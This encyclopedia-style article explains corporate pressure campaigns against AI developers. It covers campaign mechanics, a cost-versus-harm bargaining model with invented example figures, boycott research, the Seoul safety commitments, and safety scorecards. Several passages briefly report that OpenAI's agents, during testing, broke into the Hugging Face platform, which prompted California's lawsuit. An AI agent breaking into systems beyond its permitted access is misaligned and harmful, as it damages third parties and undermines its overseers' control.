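# Corporate pressure campaigns targeting AI companies

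## What corporate pressure campaigns are and which AI companies they target

A corporate pressure campaign, or corporate campaign, is an organised effort to change a company's conduct by harming its interests, threatening to do so, or offering it benefits. American trade unions gave the method its name. In the late 1970s the textile workers' union, after years of failing to win a contract at the mill owner J.P. Stevens, pressured banks and insurers with ties to the company, and Stevens signed a contract in 1980. Environmental and animal welfare groups later used similar methods on timber buyers and restaurant chains. Since 2018 employees, users, investors and nonprofit groups have used them against companies that build artificial intelligence. These campaigns have concerned military contracts, safety promises, control of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and, most recently, whether the companies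 should be training new models at all.

Corporate campaigners put pressure on a company directly, and the company can end the campaign at any time by agreeing to their demands. People who lobby for a new law work on legislators instead, and the law then binds every company in its scope, whether or not it agrees. The same people often want both. In announcing the launch of The Midas Project, a small American group that monitors AI companies, its founder described regulation as the most promising remedy for AI risk but said it was not coming quickly enough. Pressing companies directly was a way to get something in the meantime.

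A private suit for damages seeks money for past harm to the plaintiff, and the company can pay and carry on as before. Quiet advice, such as a researcher's memo to a developer's safety team, may change more than a lawsuit does, but the company loses nothing by ignoring it.

A lawsuit may or may not be part of a pressure campaign. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that five private plaintiffs and eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in mid-October 2026. (An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, who can enforce consumer law and supervise charities.) The states want financial penalties and, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models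 are aligned with human values. The second demand concerns the company's future conduct, as campaigners' demands do. But an attorney general is an official enforcing existing law, and is more accurately seen as someone campaigners try to recruit.

### The parts of a campaign

Every campaign has a target, the company it is trying to change, and an ask, the specific thing it demands of that company. It has a lever, meaning whatever would hurt the company if it refused, such as bad publicity, lost customers, lost staff or a regulator's attention. It needs a deadline, because without one the company can delay indefinitely. It also needs a way for outsiders to check whether the company did what it agreed to do.

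The Midas Project's first campaign, in 2024, targeted Cognition, a start-up then worth about $2 billion. Its product, Devin, is a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on its own. The campaign asked Cognition to publish the kind of safety policy that most leading AI companies already had, explaining how it would test Devin for dangerous behaviour. It tried to embarrass the company through a petition, social media posts, and emails and calls from volunteers. Anyone could easily have checked whether Cognition had published a policy, although publication would not have shown that the company followed it. The campaign's weakness was its lack of a deadline. The launch post gave no date, and the founder added only that the group did not plan to let up until it had won.

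One reader of that post thought the group had picked the wrong company, because Cognition built mostly on top of other companies' models, while much of the danger would arise inside the companies that train them. The founder largely agreed, but replied that the resources needed to win probably grow with the size of the target, and that Cognition was too small to ignore the campaign. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves campaigners with a trade-off, because the companies whose conduct matters most are the hardest to hurt. The campaigns that have drawn the most attention since then have targeted the largest developers anyway.

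A campaign's target is not always obvious. Animal welfare groups have pressed hospitals and universities to drop caterers that buy eggs from caged hens, and the hospital in such a case can be mistaken for the target. One proposed way to identify the target is to check which institution the campaign materials name, and another is to check which one could end the campaign by adopting its demands. By both tests, the target is the caterer. The hospital is a secondary target, meaning a customer, investor, supplier or partner that campaigners press in order to influence the target.

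The second test is harder to apply to the largest case now in court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If one defendant stopped, the plaintiffs would still have a quarrel with the other four. They want a rule for the whole industry, so their suit is close to lobbying even though it names companies. A company named alone, however, can point to its rivals. When California sued only OpenAI four days later, a company spokesperson complained to CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

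### The usual sequence

Campaigners usually start with a private approach. This takes little effort, lets the company agree without losing face, and gives campaigners something to publicize if nobody answers. The Midas Project emailed Cognition before launching its petition, then told the public that the company had not replied. Campaigners next publish a letter, with signatures that show the company who is unhappy, and then protest online or outside the office. If that fails, they turn to legal or market action, such as a complaint to a regulator, a lawsuit or a boycott. If the sequence ends, it ends in a settlement, where the company changes its conduct, policy or contract at least partly in line with the campaigners' demands, and the campaigners stop.

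Campaigns often take these steps out of order. On 28 February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would deploy its models in the Pentagon's classified network, hours after talks between the government and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had broken down. A boycott called QuitGPT surged straight away, before the protest its organisers had planned for 3 March at OpenAI's headquarters. Farrant, in *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*, reports QuitGPT's claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, a figure that counts both people who cancelled a subscription and people who shared a message or signed up on the website.

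The dispute over OpenAI's legal structure followed the usual order more closely, but it continued after OpenAI settled with state officials because the campaigners were not part of that agreement. In April 2025 critics published an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring that would have taken control of OpenAI away from its nonprofit parent. That September Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* followed up earlier correspondence by opposing a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit business. In October the two states allowed a revised restructuring, with conditions. By May 2026 a coalition had returned to ask California to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

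State officials also escalate their demands. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. California Attorney General Rob Bonta used subpoenas to investigate a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He then sued, alleging in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had answered the subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

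### The companies

Campaigners want to know who can overrule a company's management, whose money it relies on, and what it has promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all five main targets committed to publishing frontier safety policies, which state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

Two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Campaigners can quote the stated benefit but have little power to enforce it. *Not for Private Gain* points out that the directors owe the public no duty that the public can enforce in court. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they have strong financial reasons to favour profit. OpenAI and Anthropic differ from ordinary companies more in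 who picks their boards than in this legal form.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter promises that it will stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building such a system first. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business after a 2025 restructuring, and it alone appoints the board. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, though later funding may have changed those figures. *OpenAI Foundation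 Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the value of the Foundation's stake, including rights to further shares, at the end of 2025. OpenAI has not yet listed on a stock exchange. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready in 2027 and says most of its revenue now comes from businesses, according to *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (The Standard, 2026). A boycott by individual subscribers therefore affects the smaller part of its revenue.

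Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went public in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no day-to-day role in the business, holds a special share that elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders hold another that carries 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Outside shareholders cannot outvote either. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. That could happen soon, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei,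 promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety requires and not to bend to business or political pressure. Campaigners will presumably keep his statement, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* prints in full.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly listed, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each. Other investors can embarrass management but cannot outvote the founders. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, and a growing share comes from cloud computing, whose customers include governments. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

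Mark Zuckerberg has the same kind of shares at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and controls a majority of the votes by himself. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so advertisers are the obvious secondary target. Campaigners targeted them in July 2020, when more than a thousand companies paused their Facebook advertising over hate speech.

Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, among others. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued over air pollution from xAI's data centres, and the US Justice Department has sided with the company, according to RTTNews' *DOJ backs SpaceX in NAACP pollution lawsuit over xAI data centers*. Campaigners against the company may therefore face opposition from the federal government too.

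### The campaigners

Some groups want development to stop, including PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and calls for an international halt to training the most powerful general-purpose models. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, is one of the four plaintiffs in the November suit against the five companies.

Others, such as The Midas Project, want companies to make safety promises and keep them. The Midas Project takes no money from the companies it monitors or from their leaders, according to its fundraising page. Encode, founded by young activists, works mainly on legislation but filed a brief against OpenAI's restructuring. Its co-executive director, Adam Billen, argues in 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public's Right to Know* that basic transparency lets policymakers and the public keep up with AI. Experts in law, corporate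 governance and AI signed *Not for Private Gain*, as did nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, wants OpenAI's charitable assets to serve the purpose donors gave them for.

A third set of campaigns objects to how militaries and governments use AI now. In No Tech for Apartheid, Google and Amazon workers and outside organisers oppose Project Nimbus, the two companies' cloud contract with the Israeli government. QuitGPT accuses OpenAI of accepting a contract that allows "any lawful purpose", which the campaign says includes mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight.

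These aims conflict, sometimes directly. QuitGPT advises people who leave ChatGPT to try Claude or Google's Gemini, among other replacements. But No Tech for Apartheid has been fighting Google for years, and Public Citizen is asking a court to stop both Google and Anthropic from developing new models. A halt to training would not affect a cloud contract already in force, and a company could meet The Midas Project's usual demand by publishing an excellent safety policy without giving PauseAI anything. Some people do work in more than one camp. The Midas Project's founder was also a volunteer and board member for PauseAI at the time of the Cognition campaign, and valued much of the work for a moratorium while describing it as all-or-nothing. The disagreement is therefore partly about what companies can be made to do, as well as what they ought to do.

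### Timeline

- April to June 2018: Thousands of Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, and Google says it will not renew the contract.
- October 2021: Google and Amazon workers publish a letter against Project Nimbus, and No Tech for Apartheid takes up the cause.
- May 2023: PauseAI forms.
- April 2024: Google dismisses dozens of employees after No Tech for Apartheid sit-ins at its offices.
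- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for a right to warn the public about AI risks.
- 2024: The Midas Project opens its campaign against Cognition.
- April 2025: Critics of OpenAI's restructuring publish *Not for Private Gain*.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes a revised restructuring that leaves its nonprofit in control.
- February 2026: OpenAI's Pentagon deal sets off the surge in the QuitGPT boycott.
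- May 2026: EyesOnOpenAI asks California to revisit its deal with OpenAI.
- June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI.
- 14 October 2026: Eight more states announce suits against OpenAI.
- 12 November 2026: Four nonprofits sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to halt new models.
- 16 November 2026: California sues the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company over the Hugging Face attack.

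## When a company gives in, and how AI developers differ from ordinary firms

Google gave up Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018, but in 2024 it fired dozens of employees over sit-ins against Project Nimbus. One way to explain the difference is to treat a campaign as a bargain in which the company gives in when it expects to lose less by doing so than by holding out.

### The bargain

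In symbols, a company concedes when

C < p × H − R

C is the cost of conceding, such as a more expensive ingredient, a lost contract, or sales lost to a rival that didn't make the same change. H is the harm the campaign would do if it worked, and p is the chance that it works. R is what the company expects to recover after refusing, as customers return and press coverage fades.

Campaigners can influence all four. They lower C by asking for less, allowing more time, or getting rivals to accept the same terms. They raise p by signing up allies and building a record of finishing what they start. They raise H through timing, since a scandal hurts more just before a company sells shares to the public. They lower R by persisting, which favours groups that can sustain a campaign for years. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) reports that the Rainforest Action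 Network, an American environmental group that has pressed retailers, banks and car makers, expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year.

Baron and Diermeier formally model a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which the company can meet the demand and receive a reward, such as public praise or a promise of no further campaigns, or refuse and suffer harm. The company concedes only if the profit it would lose by conceding is no greater than the harm and the reward combined. The model may help explain why most real campaigns rely on harm. Praise is expensive to make valuable, because someone has to keep auditing the company that receives it, and shoppers may not respond to it anyway.

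In the basic version the harm is certain once the company refuses. A later version lets the company resist, and the probability that the campaign succeeds becomes

p = θh / (θh + f)

where θ is the public's sympathy for the cause, h is the threatened harm and f is how hard the company fights. If θh is 3 and f is 1, the campaign succeeds three times in four. If the company triples its effort, the odds fall to even. Fighting costs money whether or not it works, so the expense of it is a reason to concede.

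In this version, the company's response depends heavily on what campaigners will do after they win. The company fights from the start if they would use a victory to demand everything they can get, but if they can commit to stopping, they ask for less and the company concedes at once. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and Baron and Diermeier do not test it on a sample of campaigns. Still, it describes a real difficulty for anyone pressing an AI developer, because a group like the Midas Project can keep its own promise to stop but cannot stop PauseAI from continuing.

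### What boycotts and protests do to companies

Much of the evidence comes from Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, and his co-authors. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King studied corporate boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got heavy press coverage, and the coverage mattered more if the company's reputation had already declined.

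King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, then looked at how boycotts from the same years affected share prices. He compared each company's return on the day of the announcement and the day after with the return predicted from how its shares had moved with the market over the preceding 239 days. He excluded cases in which other big news, such as an earnings report, fell in the same two days. On average, the shares did 0.46% worse than predicted. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary from King's business school, the sample covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies. Shares fell by about 0.7% for each day of national coverage after the announcement, and about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession.

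Results for individual companies varied so widely around the half-percent average (the standard deviation was 3.62 percentage points) that nobody watching one share price could have distinguished the effect of a typical boycott from ordinary daily movement. The success rate also applies only to boycotts that reached a national newspaper, and unreported ones presumably did worse.

The initial fall in share price depended more on which company was targeted than on anything the boycotters did. Large companies lost more, and companies with plenty of spare cash lost less. Demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought extra coverage but did not affect the share price at the announcement. Companies that ranked high in *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms lost little at first but later attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, so King advised them to concede early.

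Protests seem to work in much the same way. *Social movements as extra-institutional entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007) examined protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. *New York Times* stories about them lowered a company's share price by 0.4% to 1% on average, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Longer stories lowered it more, and most of the fall came on the day of the protest and the day after. Neither the size of the protest nor the use of a boycott made any difference, according to BYU News.

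A company with bad press can also try to counter it with good publicity. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, matched 221 boycotted companies with 221 others of similar size, reputation and publicity habits. They counted each company's press releases about its good works, such as disaster relief or support for schools, in the six months before and after the boycott began. The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.42 releases to 3.37, a significant increase relative to the matched group. None of the releases mentioned the boycott. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of such releases. The releases after a boycott were no more likely to involve a donation than those before it, and the donations were no larger. In the model's terms, these companies were trying to reduce H without incurring C.

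King thinks boycotts threaten a company's reputation much more than its revenue. Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, from 2017, quotes him saying that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue", because shoppers buy out of habit and boycotters are often not the company's customers. He found that media attention predicted success better than how many people signed a petition or stopped buying. The evidence that press coverage matters is stronger than the evidence that sales hardly matter, since the 2011 study used share prices because it had no direct measure of lost revenue. King also doubted in 2017 that the old pattern would last. He thought that with so many boycotts competing for attention, companies might do better to wait.

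### The levers on an AI developer

Chatbots are easy to boycott because cancelling takes minutes and rival products do much the same job. People who sympathise with a boycott are therefore more likely to join it than if the target were a bank or a car maker, which helps explain how quickly QuitGPT surged in February 2026. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all get most of their income elsewhere, so if King is right, the number of cancellations matters chiefly because reporters write about it.

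Business customers can probably put more commercial pressure on an AI developer than the public can. The Rainforest Action Network wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, but few members of the public had heard of Boise Cascade. So it went to the copy-shop chain Kinko's and the home improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's, all of which had brands to protect. After they agreed to give up old-growth products, Boise Cascade agreed to stop logging old-growth forests. Campaigners could approach an AI developer's corporate customers in the same way, but those customers would find it harder to switch. A shop can sell wood from another forest fairly easily, while a firm that has built its software around one company's model must rework and test it before moving. Many of these customers also want better models soon, so they would be poor allies for a campaign whose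 demands would delay them.

Campaigners can put pressure on an AI developer through its researchers, which they can rarely do with an ordinary firm. Baron and Diermeier include getting students to obstruct a company's recruiting among the harms activists can inflict. For a restaurant chain that is a nuisance. For a developer, losing a few people who know how to train a leading model could set back its next product, and competitors are eager to hire them. Maven fits this account but doesn't prove it. Google may have responded differently over Nimbus because the contract was worth more to it, or because the protesters were easier to replace, and we can't tell which from the outcomes alone. Resignations also have drawbacks for campaigners, since a researcher who leaves in protest may well join another developer, and each departure leaves fewer people inside to press for change.

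AI developers depend heavily on outside capital, which ought to make them sensitive to anything that worries investors. Anthropic, with $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, is an extreme case. Activists can raise a company's cost of capital simply by creating uncertainty, and OpenAI, which hopes to be ready to list in 2027, has good reason to avoid controversy in the year before it does. Alphabet and Meta are harder to pressure through investors because their founders control the votes. Both also have large advertising businesses to fund them, and in King's sample the companies with more free cash lost less when a boycott began.

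Regulators have had more power over OpenAI than over most campaign targets. A food company can change its suppliers without asking the state, but OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring. While their decision was pending, critics could threaten OpenAI with very large harm by persuading two officials to block the restructuring. The threat shrank afterwards because undoing a completed transaction is harder than blocking a proposed one. A harm also gives campaigners leverage only if conceding to them would remove it, and they cannot make an attorney general drop a review or lawsuit the way they can call off a boycott.

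AI developers have also made promises, such as those in OpenAI's charter and the Seoul commitments, that few ordinary firms match in scope. Campaigners who ask a company to keep its own promise do not have to persuade anyone that the demand is reasonable, and a broken promise makes a good news story. The Rainforest Action Network reasoned similarly when it chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign. General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly, but Ford had pledged to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles and then backed out. Ford's chairman also had a record of supporting environmental causes, and its single prominent brand was easier to attack.

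A company could conclude from Ford's experience that it should promise less. Baron and Diermeier show that if campaigners will not commit to sparing a company that improves voluntarily, the company gains nothing by improving first, because the campaign will start from the improved position and ask for more. They also show why a company inclined to give in might pick fights with regulators or shareholders to look stubborn. Campaigns that punish only broken promises therefore risk leading companies to make fewer promises. Google has dropped its pledge on weapons, so campaigners can no longer accuse it of breaking that pledge.

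### What weakens the levers

The first company to concede is at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on as before. After three years of resistance, Citigroup agreed to the Rainforest Action Network's terms on lending to environmentally damaging projects. Its chief executive, Charles Prince, then offered to telephone the next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same. The network accepted, and Bank of America gave in immediately, while JP Morgan Chase held out for a year. Campaigners like this pattern, and it can also reduce the first company's disadvantage, provided that company believes the others will follow soon.

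Such a belief is harder for AI developers to sustain. A bank that turns down a destructive loan loses that loan, but a developer that pauses for some months may lose its place to a competitor that did not. That competitor may be in China, beyond the reach of most Western campaigns. OpenAI's complaint in November 2026 that California was singling it out was a legal defence, but it also expressed a commercial worry that any developer in its position would have.

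Governments also push AI companies in the opposite direction from campaigners. When Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, so the Pentagon changed suppliers without changing what it wanted. In an ordinary consumer campaign, the government is usually uninvolved or a possible ally, but here it is a large customer.

A campaign's biggest weakness may be the size of its demand. Baron and Diermeier cite a study by Monroe Friedman, which found that the animal rights group PETA succeeded in its campaigns against animal testing by cosmetics companies but failed against pharmaceutical companies. They suggest that the public finds it easier to take part in a campaign against cosmetics. The size of the demand probably mattered too, since giving up animal tests would have disrupted a drug company's business far more than a cosmetics company's.

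A former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, has objected to using such campaigns on AI developers at all, because pressure works only where a campaign can cost a company more than giving in would. This principle restates the bargaining rule and is hard to disagree with, but how much it rules out depends on the size of the two costs.

### Eggs and a month's delay

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule, except where the text says otherwise.

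Suppose a restaurant chain with revenue of $1 billion a year uses 50 million eggs a year, and cage-free eggs cost four cents more each. Switching would cost $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years. Suppose also that a successful campaign would cost the chain $30 million in lost sales and advertising over the same period.

Now suppose that campaigners ask an AI developer with revenue of $60 billion a year to delay its next model by one month. The developer would keep selling its existing models, so it would lose only the sales the new model would have added. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, a month without it would cost $1 billion. Some computing capacity would also stand idle. Anthropic, for example, has $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due within a year, or about $5.8 billion a month. If a tenth of a similar bill went to waste, the developer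 would lose another $0.6 billion. If customers worth 3% of annual revenue also moved to a rival that released its model on time, the developer would lose a further $1.8 billion, bringing the total cost of the delay to $3.4 billion.

If all 1.5 million people QuitGPT claimed in its first surge had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year, the loss would be $360 million. This estimate is generous, since the claim covered more than cancellations. Losing business customers worth four times as much would bring the total harm to $1.8 billion.

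| | Restaurant chain | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of conceding (C) | $6 million | $3.4 billion |
| Harm if the campaign works (H) | $30 million | $1.8 billion |
| Chance that it works (p) | 50% | 50% |
| Expected recovery (R) | $5 million | $0.3 billion |
| Expected damage (p × H − R) | $10 million | $0.6 billion |
| Outcome | Concedes | Holds out |

The campaign against the developer threatens sixty times as much damage as the one against the restaurant chain, and still fails. But the same campaign would easily win a cheaper concession. If writing and publishing a safety policy cost the developer $20 million, including staff time to follow it, the developer would be foolish to accept $600 million of expected damage to avoid it. The former campaigner's objection is therefore strong against demands for delay but weak against demands for disclosure, at least as long as disclosure does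 not commit the company to later delays.

The 3% of revenue that goes to a rival is the largest part of the cost and also the least certain. If every developer delayed together, that part would vanish and the cost would fall to $1.6 billion, which is still more than the $0.6 billion the campaign threatens. But suppose there is also a one in ten chance that a court will order a six-month halt, costing the same $3.4 billion a month, and that agreeing to the one-month delay would remove that risk. The expected damage would rise by about $2 billion, to $2.6 billion. The developer would then agree to delay if its rivals did the same, but would still refuse to delay alone.

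## Public campaigns over safety commitments

Publishing a safety policy is much easier for an AI developer than delaying a model, so campaigners worried about safety have mostly asked companies for policies and then checked whether the companies followed them. An outside group records the exact wording of a company's promise, compares it with what the company does, and publicises any gap. This works only if the promise is specific enough for people to tell whether it was broken, and if the group has an audience whose opinion the company cares about.

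### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea, the hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

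Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without precautions, and to give examples. It also agreed to explain how it would choose precautions to keep its models below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model crossed one. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precaution was enough. Finally, it promised to be open about how it was carrying out these commitments, and to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders played in judging the risks.

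The text gives the companies considerable discretion. They need to consider outside tests only "as appropriate", and they can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They can change their approach later as long as they publish their reasons. The commitments are voluntary, and the text assigns nobody to check compliance. Ben Garfinkel, director of the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed the commitments partly because he expected them to help the public judge whether a company was doing enough. In practice, the public has relied on a few small nonprofits to do the checking.

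### Cognition, which had promised nothing

The Midas Project opened its campaign against Cognition on 13 June 2024, three weeks after the summit, according to the date on *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024). Cognition had not signed the commitments, so the group could accuse it only of lagging behind its industry, not of breaking a promise.

This was a weaker accusation, and Cognition had little reason to answer it. The public was also an odd audience for the campaign, since few people who might sign a petition would ever buy a coding agent. A commenter on the launch post suggested targeting employees, regulators and investors instead, and Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, welcomed the advice.

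The campaign does not seem to have succeeded. The Midas Project wanted to know how Cognition tested its products, but Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* sets rules for customers and encourages them to have people review the code the products write. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies eighteen months after the campaign began. Cognition was not among them.

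### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Midas Project next graded all sixteen Seoul signatories in a tracker and announced the results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. According to The Midas Project (2025), ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague even in the better frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

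Some of the frameworks also had escape clauses. Google wrote that it might adopt its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised security measures as far as they were "commercially practicable", which Meta itself would judge.

METR asks only whether a company has published a frontier safety policy, which is an easier question than The Midas Project asked. The status of the sixteen companies as of December 2025 was as follows.

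| What the company had published | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| A frontier safety policy | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten out of sixteen is a respectable result for a voluntary promise, but the trackers can't take much credit for it. Several companies had begun publishing such policies in 2023, before they promised anything in Seoul, and others published as the governments' deadline approached, before anyone had graded them. The latecomers' behavior after the deadline is a better test of public shaming. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed the same four signatories without a framework in March 2025 and again in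 December. The Midas Project's F grades apparently did not lead any of them to publish one in that time. These companies may have less to fear from an American watchdog than OpenAI or Google does, since three of the four are based in China, the United Arab Emirates and France.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. It did not publish a safety report describing how it had tested the model and what it had found. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had broken promises made at the Seoul summit and, earlier, at the White House. In July 2023, Google and other companies had promised the Biden administration a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art.

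The White House pledge fits the case better than the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations, but not with each release or by a set date.

Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its safety commitments "inaccurate". Three weeks after the release, it published a six-page model card summarising the model and its testing, which one AI governance expert described as "meager", according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. PauseAI then organised a demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the demonstration as the group's biggest yet. The group also published *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline of the release, the card and Google's later edits to the card.

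Members of PauseAI's British branch then emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, signed by 60 parliamentarians from several parties. According to TIME, they included the former defence secretary Des Browne and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. PauseAI UK (2025) expressed "profound concern" that DeepMind had failed to honour the Seoul commitments, and Nolan (2025) reported the accusation for business readers in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The signatories wanted DeepMind to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

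Meta and xAI had worse records than DeepMind, since they published less about their testing. But DeepMind is the only leading developer with its headquarters in Britain, where PauseAI UK's members can write to their MPs, and it had a better reputation to protect.

The campaign led DeepMind to confirm to TIME that it had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to the model before release. Google published the model card before the demonstration and the letter, so neither could have prompted it. Press coverage in early April might have, though Google may have intended to publish a card all along. The timeline would have been a more valuable concession, because without one campaigners have to start again each time a report is late.

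### Scorecards

Scorecards let campaigners keep pressure on companies between scandals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*, most recently in July 2026.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, published test results and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains, using the American scale on which an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

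The table compares the result with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out in December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
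| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points but fell from a C+ to a C, and the institute still gives it a C+ in another part of the July edition. The two sets of scores also aren't strictly comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI's loss of half a point is harder to dismiss. For the first time, the company also didn't return the survey, which counts against it because answering is one of the indicators.

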